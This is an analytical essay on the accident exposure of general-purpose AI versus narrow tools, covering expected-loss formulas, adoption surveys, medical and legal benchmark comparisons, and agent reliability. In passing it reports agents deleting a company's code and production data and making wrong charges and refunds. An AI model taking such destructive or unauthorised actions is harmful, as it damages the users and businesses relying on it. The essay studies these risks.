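# Accident Exposure from General-Purpose AI Systems Compared with Narrow Tools

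## What is accident exposure, and how do general-purpose systems differ from narrow tools?

In one day, a person may ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to explain a clause in a lease, check whether two medicines are safe to take together and repair a piece of computer code. A hospital may use software to check several hundred chest X-rays a day for signs of pneumonia, and the software receives no other kind of input. ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI system, which means it can do many different tasks, including some its developer did not plan for. The X-ray software is a narrow tool. Its makers built and tested it for one defined task, and the hospital uses it only for that.

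General-purpose AI systems and narrow tools can both make errors that hurt people. Accident exposure is the number of opportunities a system has to do harm. Road-safety statisticians measure it in miles driven; for an AI system, the unit may be a scan, a decision or a conversation. A system that people use for many tasks has more kinds of opportunity to do harm than one that only reads X-rays. It is harder to say whether it also causes more accidents, or more serious ones, because broad systems usually differ from narrow tools in other ways too.

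### Accidents, incidents and rates

An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user of a system intended, while misuse is harm that the user intended. The two are often listed together. For example, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) opens with a list of recent harms that includes a $25.6 million financial scam and the deletion of all of a company's code. Only the deletion was an accident. A more reliable model would have made the deletion less likely, but might have made the scam easier.

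*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of recorded incidents for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, identifies three unintentional mechanisms: errors and malfunctions of the AI system, failures of the people who oversee it, and "integration harm", where a system works as designed in a setting that does not suit it. Many cases fall between accident and intent because a company neglected to consider a harm or recklessly ignored one that it could easily have foreseen. Hoffmann treats these cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary, and so counts some reckless harms as accidents, as the definition above would.

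Excluding misuse matters when comparing the accident exposure of general-purpose systems and narrow tools. Hoffmann finds more reports of malicious misuse for general-purpose models than for specialised systems, because a model that does many things well is easy to misuse in many ways. Counting misuse together with accidents would make general-purpose systems seem more accident-prone for reasons that have little to do with their reliability.

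"Incident" is a broader term than "accident". It covers any recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, whether by accident or misuse. Wei and Heim divide incidents into harm events and near misses, and use "hazards" for the flaws in a system that precede them. For example, a model's tendency to confuse the names of two drugs is a hazard. If a pharmacist asks about one of the drugs and gets the wrong dose, the result is a near miss if the pharmacist notices the error, and a harm event if the patient takes the dose and falls ill. As of July 2025, experts had not agreed on a common definition of an AI incident, so two collections of incidents may differ simply because their editors defined the term differently.

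The failure rate is the share of uses in which a system makes an error that could do harm. The accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure. A system with a high failure rate can have a low accident rate if somebody catches the errors in time. Accidents can also happen without an error. In one of Hoffmann's examples, Amazon's product search promoted popular and relevant items, as it normally does, and placed vaccine misinformation above accurate books as a result.

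Some invented numbers show what exposure adds. Let the X-ray software and a chatbot each cause one accident per million uses. At 200,000 scans a year, the hospital can expect one accident in five years. At a billion uses a week, the chatbot's owner can expect a thousand accidents a week. Each use is as safe in one case as in the other, and a patient deciding whether to rely on either system should care about that. A regulator or an insurer has to care about the thousand. (How much they cost is a further matter, which depends on human review and on the damage per accident as well as on volume and error rates.)

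The choice of exposure unit can also affect the comparison. A scan is a single task, but a conversation may contain thirty answers, and an agent (an AI system that carries out a series of actions through software tools) may take hundreds of steps on a single request. The same agent will look far more dangerous if accidents are measured per request rather than per step.

### Breadth, scale and autonomy

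Discussions of general-purpose AI tend to group three separate properties: how many tasks a system can do (breadth), how widely people use it (scale), and how much it does without a person (autonomy). Ordinary examples show that a system can have one of these without the others.

Hoffmann classifies search ranking, which has a single purpose, as a narrow tool, but it serves a huge number of people and shows them results that nobody has checked first. Conversely, a general-purpose model can be put to a narrow use. For example, OpenAI might build a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company on GPT-5, one of its general-purpose models. Customers would ask the chatbot about their policies, even though the underlying model could also write poetry or debug software.

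Whether the insurer's chatbot is a general-purpose system depends on the definition. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) counts any system that contains at least one general-purpose model, so the chatbot qualifies. The paper also counts a model confined to biology if it can both solve chemical synthesis equations and generate treatment plans. This definition suits regulators who want to know what is inside a product. For accidents, the more useful measure of breadth is the range of tasks people can give the system once it is in service.

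A system's autonomy can change while its breadth stays about the same. ChatGPT originally returned text, and the user decided what to do with it. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots within the same product. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot is always on and acts without a prompt. It watches connected email and calendars for changes, browses websites from its own remote computer and, with permission, signs in to the user's accounts. The user still confirms every payment. In December OpenAI extended dots from its more expensive plans to the $20-a-month plan, which also increased scale. If accidents among ChatGPT users rose in the following months, autonomy and scale would both be more plausible causes than breadth.

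An older CSET paper, *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), supports treating autonomy, scale and breadth separately. It predates the mass use of chatbots, and its fictional disasters all involve systems with one job, such as a power-dispatch program or a ship's vision system. It names five factors that make severe accidents more likely: competitive pressure, complexity, operation too fast for human intervention, untrained or distracted users, and the use of one model in many places at once. Speed relates to autonomy and the last factor is scale, but the list does not include breadth.

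A fair comparison therefore changes one property at a time. To isolate breadth, one would give the same task, users and human review to a general-purpose system and to a tool built for that task. To isolate autonomy, one would run the same system with and without a person approving each action. Actual deployments rarely change only one property. For example, a firm that buys a general-purpose model for its legal department can extend it to accounting at little extra cost, which increases both breadth and scale.

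### The operating domain

A system's operating domain is the set of tasks and conditions for which it has been tested and approved. For the X-ray software, a description of the domain might fit on a page: certain makes of machine, adult patients, frontal images, and one disease. When a child's X-ray arrives, staff can see that it falls outside the domain and send it to a radiologist.

The boundary matters because machine-learning systems are especially likely to fail outside it. Engineers call a difference between the inputs a system receives and its training data "distributional shift", and Arnold and Toner stress that even a subtle difference can cause a failure. CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* attributes most failures in AI applications to data, users or conditions unlike those in which the system was developed, or to other unintended biases. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a phone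 app for spotting skin cancer does very well in field tests and millions of Americans download it. Years later, researchers discover that it misses cancers on dark skin, because its developer had trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. Although the app had a single, narrow task, nobody had identified the limits of the domain in which it worked.

A general-purpose system usually lacks a closed domain from the start, because the user picks the task when using it. Its developer can test samples of legal, medical and coding questions. Arnold and Toner observe of AI models generally that checking a sample may show that a system behaves acceptably on average but gives no assurance about extreme cases. Wei and Heim add that new capabilities may emerge after release and bring unanticipated kinds of incident.

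The tasks people bring to a general-purpose system also change over time. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer work on ChatGPT, has said that early use was mostly writing and coding help, and that users have shifted over the past year into finance and health questions (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, Free Press Journal). The use of X-ray software cannot shift in this way, because nobody can ask it a tax question.

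The difference is one of degree. The insurer can limit its chatbot to one domain by testing it on policy questions and blocking the rest, and people do use narrow tools in settings they don't suit. But it is easier to notice when a narrow tool is being used outside its domain. A chatbot may answer a question it handles badly in the same fluent prose as one it handles well, and the question-and-answer interface, which Arnold and Toner call deceptively simple, gives an untrained user little reason to suspect a problem.

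### How widely people use these systems

ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users at the start of December 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported by Mediasat. It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, according to the table of OpenAI's announcements in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report.

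These numbers are counts of people, but exposure consists of uses. Someone who asks one question a week is counted the same as someone who asks three hundred. Fry gave one figure that is closer to what we need to calculate an accident rate. According to Free Press Journal, Fry said users create 1.5 billion images a week.

The main US source of data on business use of AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The Bureau asks each firm about its use of AI in the previous two weeks, but it has changed the question twice.

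| What the Bureau asks about | When | Share of firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | until November 2025 | from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% |
| AI in any business function | November 2025 to October 2026 | from 17.3% to 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence", formerly AI, in any business function | since October 19, 2026 | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The figures in the first row come from Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group. The later figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Where the copy overlaps with the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), it matches the Bureau's range of 17% to 20%.

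The jump between the first and second rows does not measure growth, because the wording of the question changed. A shop that used AI only to answer customer emails could truthfully say no to the old question and yes to the new one. Willison's charts show the share among firms with at least 250 employees going from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% the following February, a period that includes the change of wording. The rise within the second row compares answers to the same question, and it is substantial for eleven months. The latest wording change followed an executive order on the government's vocabulary, and the first two results suggest that the change made little difference. About a quarter of US employer firms now report using AI.

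Estimates of AI use depend on whether they count firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by employment raised the figure to 32%. In a separate survey cited in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025.

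None of these business figures separates general-purpose systems from narrow ones. Until October 2026, the Bureau listed machine learning, voice recognition and virtual agents as examples of AI, so a factory with a fault-detecting camera and a law office with a chatbot would both have reported using AI.

### Does breadth matter, or context?

The argument that breadth raises accident risk begins with the claim that broader systems have more opportunities to fail. Wei and Heim argue that systems that can be used in any domain may cause many kinds of harm in many settings. They cite normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable over time in complex systems. Arnold and Toner made a related argument about AI as a whole, that a technology present throughout society creates "endless opportunities for things to go awry".

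Hoffmann emphasizes context and governance, arguing that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capabilities, that many recorded incidents involve single-purpose systems, and that attention to models alone would miss failures of oversight and mismatches between a system and its setting. This evidence concerns capability rather than breadth. It also comes from a database of press reports rather than counts of use, so it cannot show which kind of system has more accidents for the same exposure.

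## How do volume, error rate, review and cost combine into expected losses?

Four numbers determine what a system's accidents cost on a given task: how often people use it, how often it fails, how many of those failures somebody catches, and how much damage each of the others does. The expected loss is the average cost of accidents over a period. To get it, multiply the four numbers for each task and add up the results:

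Expected loss = sum over tasks of N × p × (1 − d) × c

N is the number of uses in the period, p is the failure rate, and d is the share of failures that human review catches in time, so 1 − d is the share that gets through. The last term, c, is the average cost of one accident, which might lead to a refund, a lawsuit or a hospital stay. Each task needs its own four numbers, because a chatbot may be good at summarising letters and bad at working out drug doses, and a wrong dose costs far more than a poor summary.

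Multiplying p by 1 − d, the share of errors that reviewers miss, gives the accident rate per use, and multiplying that rate by N gives the number of accidents. Halving N, p or c halves the loss. The effect of a change in d depends on the share of errors reviewers already miss. Raising d from 50% to 60% cuts the loss by a fifth, while lowering it from 99% to 98% doubles the loss.

The formula leaves out the cost of the reviewers' time, the value of the work, and accidents that happen without an error, such as Amazon's promotion of vaccine misinformation. Because it gives an average, it counts a hundred accidents of $1,000 the same as one of $100,000. A fault that hits many users at once can make the worst years much worse without changing the average.

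In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) make a similar split when they study trends, estimating exposure separately from harm per unit of exposure. The latter corresponds to p × (1 − d) × c. If exposure grows while harm per exposure falls or stays flat, they call the trend "mitigating" and take it as a sign that safeguards are working. Total harm can still rise under that label. For example, if exposure grows by half and harm per exposure falls by a fifth, total harm rises by a fifth.

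### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses a narrow tool to check 100,000 invoices a year, and the tool gets 1% of them, or 1,000, wrong. Staff catch 80% of the errors, and each of the remaining 200 costs $500, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year.

The company then gives the same invoices to a general-purpose system that errs on 0.5% of them. Staff check its work less carefully and catch half of its 500 errors. The other 250 cost $125,000. The company loses more money than it did with the narrow tool, even though the new system errs half as often. Staff would have to catch 60% of the new system's errors to bring losses down to the narrow tool's level.

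The company already pays for the general-purpose system, so it also uses the system for nine other tasks, such as answering customers and drafting contracts. Each task has 100,000 uses a year, an error rate of 2%, review that catches half the errors and a cost of $500 per accident. The nine tasks produce 9,000 accidents a year and add $4.5 million to expected losses, for a total of $4.625 million.

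That total is 46 times the narrow tool's loss, but only $25,000 of the difference comes from the invoices. The average accident rate would also mislead a buyer. The general-purpose system has 9.25 accidents per thousand uses across all ten tasks but only 2.5 on the invoices, against 2 for the narrow tool. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of comparison in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* and ask evaluators to match the conditions of use before comparing rates.

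### Gross accidents and net harm

The $4.5 million is the gross loss from every accident the system causes on the nine tasks. Net harm is this gross loss minus the losses that would have happened without the system, so to calculate it we need to know who or what did the work before.

| Work the general-purpose system takes on | Loss before | Loss after | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices, previously checked by the narrow tool | $100,000 | $125,000 | +$25,000 |
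| Nine tasks, previously done by people at 3% error with the same review | $6.75 million | $4.5 million | −$2.25 million |
| Nine tasks that nobody did before | $0 | $4.5 million | +$4.5 million |
| Nine tasks, previously done by people, with review falling from 50% to 10% | $6.75 million | $8.1 million | +$1.35 million |

The general-purpose system causes the same 9,000 accidents in the second and third rows. In the second row it prevents more accidents than it causes, since people doing the same work would have had 13,500. In the third row every accident is additional. (The work may still be worth doing, if it brings in more than $4.5 million.)

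Review of the system's output could become much worse than review of the employees' work before the saving in the second row disappeared. Total losses would rise only if review caught fewer than 25% of the system's errors, as in the last row. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect some decline in review. They argue that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either people start approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins.

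The gross figure matters to an insurer that covers the company's AI errors, because it has to pay for all 9,000 accidents even though employees would have made more mistakes. A regulator deciding whether to allow the system should consider the net change and who bears it, because total losses can fall while a group that was fairly safe before, such as customers who write in a second language, becomes worse off.

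Most companies would use the system for a mix of existing and new work. If two-thirds of its uses on the nine tasks replace human work and one-third are new, the losses avoided equal the losses added. With a larger share of new uses, total losses rise even though the system errs less often than people do.

### Do general-purpose systems replace old work or add new work?

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives only indirect evidence on the mixture. The most detailed is in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* by Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026). In August 2026 they asked software developers at Microsoft whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. They invited 4,000 developers and analysed 331 answers. In 45% of the answers, developers described familiar work they now did faster. Another 36.9% described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort,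 and 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents. The rest named no specific task.

About half of the answers therefore described work that the developers had not been doing before, compared with one-third in the example. But these are shares of answers, and a developer who mentions one new project may still spend most of the week on old ones. Although the question invited people to name something new, 45% described old work. However, the researchers' category for faster work includes doing more of it, which also adds uses. They had no category for replacing narrow tools.

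Evidence from other settings also suggests that new use is common. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on agentic AI, asked participants whether they could have completed their own part of a task without AI. Of the 56 participants, 27 reported tasks that would not have been attempted, so these tasks were not limited to a few enthusiasts. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), a study of how people use Anthropic's Claude models, suggests that new product features were enabling different types of work as well as speeding up existing tasks. It also found that users were delegating more, and put automation at 49% of use, or 45% when an older model did the analysis. The automation figure does not show whether a delegated task was previously done by a colleague, by software or by nobody.

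Usage data sorted by occupation also omit tasks people do outside a job, such as work in the home. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study of this type, acknowledges this limitation in its own categories. They would not cover a parent who asks a chatbot about a child's fever, although an error there could do serious harm.

New work may also get weaker review than old work, because people are often worse at checking work they could not have done themselves. Choudhuri and colleagues worry about developers becoming "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. Suppose three of the nine tasks in the example are new and review catches only 10% of their errors, while review of the other six still catches half. The savings and additional losses then no longer cancel out, and total losses rise by $1.2 million.

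Replacement is also harder to distinguish from new use when a task becomes cheaper. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan (2026) gave several examples of demand growing as tasks became cheaper or faster. Radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically and their employment has grown. AI has made lawsuits easier to file, which means more work for lawyers. In the worked example, the general-purpose system makes a third fewer errors than people, but total losses still rise if lower prices increase the number of uses by more than half.

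These studies give good reason to think that new use is substantial, at least in software, but they do not settle which kind of use dominates, and they contain very little evidence about narrow tools. For now, any claim that general-purpose AI has raised or lowered total accident losses depends on an assumption about what people would otherwise have done.

### Does danger slow adoption?

The worked example gives every task the same volume and the same cost per accident. In practice, organisations may be slow to use AI where mistakes are expensive, which would keep N small where c is large. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

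"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of an AI method from the development of products and their slow adoption by people and organisations. Benefits and accidents come mostly from use, so a better model in a laboratory does little harm by itself. When the stakes are high, testers struggle to anticipate every condition a complex model will face, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration demand evidence before approving it. Developers also can't gather experience quickly, because each expansion of use has to be safe enough to justify the next one. Self-driving cars took more than two decades for this reason. The paper also predicts that badly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense, and cites Cruise, a self-driving company with a worse safety record than Waymo, which lost its licence and fell behind.

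Slow adoption can offset a high cost per accident, but only if it is very slow. Suppose an accident in one of the nine tasks costs $50,000 instead of $500. At 100,000 uses a year, that task alone would lose $50 million. If the company cautiously limited it to 1,000 uses, it would lose $500,000, the same as each of the other eight. At 5,000 uses, still only 5% of an ordinary task's volume, it would lose $2.5 million.

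In health care, the evidence partly supports the argument. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) discusses an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI, often for mundane tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% of doctors said they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. That is slow growth in a use where mistakes matter, although the figures are old by the standards of this field. To explain why caution makes sense, the guide also cites a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, which performed well in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. However, hospitals were already using the tool, so caution had not prevented the exposure.

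For government and insurance, they draw on their list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, child maltreatment and insurance risk. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical techniques and none used transformers, the design behind current chatbots, so the exposure came from simpler, narrower tools. This supports the claim that institutions are slow to adopt new methods for consequential decisions. They also say that such applications have proliferated, so the list does not show that automated decisions are rare.

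Their example from finance is less reassuring. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, and regulators introduced new curbs afterwards. Firms had already adopted the technology widely before the accident showed what limits it needed. In law, the growth in lawsuits that Narayanan describes suggests that AI use is rising, but it doesn't measure the rate of adoption. The Census Bureau's headline figures don't help with any of these sectors, because they count a bank that writes newsletters with a chatbot the same as one that uses AI to approve loans.

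*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, rejects much of the wider argument but agrees that adoption in safety-critical fields is slow. The more serious problem for accident exposure is that people can use a general-purpose system in a field without any organisation adopting it. Mengesha and colleagues report that healthcare organisations' caution in adopting AI has led consumers to use general-purpose systems as health tools by default. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide lists malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation as protections against reckless use in medicine, but these constrain doctors much more than they constrain a patient at home, who may have nobody to check the answer. Caution in hospitals can therefore move some uses to a setting where d in the formula is close to zero.

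Narrow tools rarely spread in this way, since a patient can't run a hospital's sepsis software at home. Whether the chatbot increases net harm still depends on whether the patient would otherwise have seen a doctor, searched the web or gone without advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since stated the limits of their argument more explicitly. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) applies the slow-diffusion argument to labour-market effects and treats deliberate misuse separately, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Patients can also use AI on their phones without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

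Narayanan also said in his keynote that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings and running automatically. This is a judgement about what works well, and companies can ignore it. He added that many firms had rushed to automate business processes with agents and were now discovering problems, including deleted production data. The market may correct such mistakes, but only after accidents have happened.

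Kapoor and Narayanan's most recent statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published in November with Rishi Bommasani to announce a new research organisation. They still hold that human and organisational change limits the pace of social transformation more than AI capabilities do, and they list the pace of adoption among the things that need better evidence. Accident exposure could grow quickly even if they are right. For example, patients can already ask a chatbot about their symptoms, although reorganising their hospital around AI may take decades.

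## Does a general-purpose system fail more often than a tool built for the task?

The invoice example assumed that a general-purpose system made half as many errors as the narrow tool it replaced. Real comparisons sometimes favor the general-purpose system and sometimes the narrow tool, depending on the task, the scoring and how much work went into adapting the general-purpose system.

Most of the recent studies come from medicine, and many of the specialised systems they examine are broader than software that checks X-rays for one disease. A tool that answers any clinical question a doctor types, for example, is narrow only compared with a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT.

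### Clinical questions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often medical advice from AI systems could cause harm. They started with 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and added 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, for benefit and harm. The researchers then tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering.

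Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the system left out something the patient needed. Part of the gap came from the wording of the researchers' prompts. When the prompts encouraged complete answers, the general-purpose models improved and the clinical tools got worse, although the clinical tools stayed ahead of the four best general-purpose models.

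Doctors also preferred a specialised tool in a blinded comparison by Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. The researchers took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, and gave them to OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models. Then 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and judged the answers about equal in the rest. Claude Opus 4.8 came closer, but physicians still preferred OpenEvidence in 38% of comparisons.

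These preferences can't be converted into error rates, because a doctor may prefer the more precise of two correct answers or the less dangerous of two wrong ones. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence ran the survey, although the researchers had no affiliation with the company. Only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted finished the evaluation.

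An earlier study found the opposite: general-purpose tools beat specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several measures. Feng and colleagues point out that its questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT system and that 12 physicians at one institution graded the answers. In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of system that was rated better. Doctors may take different questions to different products, so both results could be right for the questions tested. On HealthBench, a separate set of health questions, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but its margin of wins over losses fell from 25 percentage points to 14.

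Models given extra training on medical text have shown a less consistent advantage than purpose-built products. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma model, often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones. The models differed in size, age and overall ability, so the result does not show that medical training is useless.

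*PsychiatryBench* shows that models with similar average scores can differ on individual tasks. MedGemma scored 78.5% overall, close to the 80.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. It did better than nearly all the general-purpose models at classifying specific disorders. On management plans it scored 81.7%, while the best general-purpose models scored about 96% on open-ended tasks of this sort. A clinic's choice between them would depend on which task it needed done.

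The scoring method can change an error rate more than the choice of model can. *KlinikeBench* (2026), which tested only general-purpose models, counts a case as fully right if the model makes the correct diagnosis, takes every required clinical action and asks every essential question. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but got only 29.4% fully right. Its error rate is 9% if only wrong diagnoses count as errors, and 71% if every case that isn't fully right counts. Some omissions would do no harm, but others would leave a patient without a necessary test.

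### Medical images and hospital triage

*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, a paper by MedGemma's developers, reports that MedGemma did better on medical image tasks than much larger general-purpose models. The comparison model that needed the most computation used 500 times as much as the smallest MedGemma. For a hospital with one imaging task and a limited budget, that difference could matter more than a point or two of accuracy.

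A wider comparison, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to specialised models. It tested 18 models on 12 public datasets covering radiology, pathology, skin and eye disease. It compared medical models with general-purpose models of similar size from the same family, which removes some of the differences that complicate the HIV study. For diagnosis, it scored how well each model ranked images with a disease above images without it. For multiple-choice and yes/no questions, it counted correct answers.

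Without further training, the medical models did better than general-purpose models on some datasets, mainly those with types of image they had been trained on, but this advantage varied across datasets and model families. After a little training on the task, general-purpose models often matched or beat medical models that had received no such training. A hospital comparing products as supplied could therefore reach a different conclusion from one with the data and staff to adapt a model.

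*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* provides the most direct example of a narrow tool, software that sorts patients' requests for an online hospital. The researchers trained MacBERT, a small language model, on the hospital's own data. It outperformed two far larger models, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and the medical HuatuoGPT-II. Despite its extensive medical knowledge, HuatuoGPT-II scored only 0.595 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Sorting requests mostly required knowledge of the hospital's administrative categories. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because only MacBERT was trained on the hospital's data.

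### Law and coding

The best-known comparison in legal research, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions in 2024. The products gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support their answers, for 17% to 33% of questions. GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, did so for 43%.

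By October 2025 the gap looked much smaller. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tested ChatGPT and three legal research tools on a similar number of questions for its *Legal AI Report*. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall. Accuracy was about 80% for both kinds of system, but the legal tools were better at citing authoritative sources. Vals AI tested different legal products from the Stanford team, so the two studies do not show how much any one product improved.

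In coding, specialised products usually run on general-purpose models. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, for example, is GPT-5 with further training for programming. When releasing it in September 2025, OpenAI reported that the two models scored less than two percentage points apart on a standard test of fixing software bugs. On refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, GPT-5-Codex succeeded on 51% of tasks and GPT-5 on 34%. These are the developer's own figures, but they suggest that the benefit of specialisation can vary a lot even within one field.

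### Consistency and average accuracy

Two systems with the same average accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose a company tests two agents on ten kinds of refund request, and each agent gets 80% right. Agent A always succeeds at eight kinds and always fails at the other two. Agent B succeeds at every kind four times out of five. The company can find the two kinds Agent A fails at by testing each kind once, and then send those requests to a person. Agent B would also fail about twice in a round of tests, but usually on different kinds of request each time, so it could pass every test of an important kind and still get one wrong later.

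Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a simple formula. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is:

Consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always or never completes it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. Averaged over the ten kinds of request, Agent A scores 1 and Agent B scores 0.36, but both have a failure rate of 20% in the expected-loss formula. Because Agent A consistently fails the same kinds of request, the company can plan for its failures by checking those requests more carefully or by not giving them to the agent.

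The Princeton researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. The GAIA set had 165 tasks involving web browsing and handling files, and the τ-bench set had 26 customer-service tasks with actions such as issuing refunds. The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made software tools fail at random.

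Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. Agents that could solve a task often failed to repeat it under the same conditions. Most models coped well when a tool broke, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Wu and colleagues similarly found that in medical cases, every system did worse when doctors changed details that should not have affected the advice, although the clinical tools' performance dropped less than that of the general-purpose models.

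Some kinds of reliability did improve. Recent models' stated confidence matched their actual success rates more closely than before. But they didn't reliably state more confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so users couldn't depend on it to decide when to check. On τ-bench, the newest models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were low or moderate in severity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

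All 15 models are general-purpose, so the study cannot show whether narrow tools are more consistent. One result suggests they may be, since reliability improved moderately on the structured customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA's open-ended ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structure makes consistent behaviour easier, though the benchmarks' difficulty or the testing method may also explain the difference. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt the same task.

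*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a related gap in the length of tasks that models complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people need for each task, most of which involve software, and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its "50% time horizon", was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. At 80% success, it was only about 15 minutes.

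The length of task that the best model completes half the time can also grow faster than the length it completes 80% of the time. METR's first estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A few months later, its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, more than double, but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR has since revised its tests, and newer models complete much longer tasks, so these figures show how large the gap can get rather than what current models can do.

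A system that succeeds 80% of the time still fails one task in five. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve kept its shape, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds or less. This is a rough extrapolation into the part of the curve with the least evidence, but it shows why a headline about hour-long tasks is a poor guide to the error rates that matter for accidents.

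### How many tests would be enough?

These percentages are not accident rates, because a benchmark does not measure human review or the harm an error does. A benchmark may also contain many hard cases that are rare in practice. Lin and colleagues argue that a benchmark score supports a claim about a system only if the tested task matches the ability in question.

Benchmarks are also too small to rule out rare failures. Suppose a system fails in a share p of its uses and each test is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after n clean tests:

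95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 if one test fails.

The medical studies are far from this scale. Even if a system passed all 1,100 tasks in *First, do NOHARM*, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%. That figure is too low, because the tasks are versions of only 100 cases and a system that handles one version well will probably handle the others. Counting only the 100 cases as independent tests raises the upper bound to 3%.

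Running 30,000 tests may be practical for a narrow tool. A general-purpose system that does a thousand different kinds of task would need about 30 million tests to meet the same standard on each. Physicians in the OpenEvidence comparison took a median of about two minutes per rating. At that speed, grading 30,000 answers would take roughly 1,000 hours, and grading 30 million would take roughly a million.

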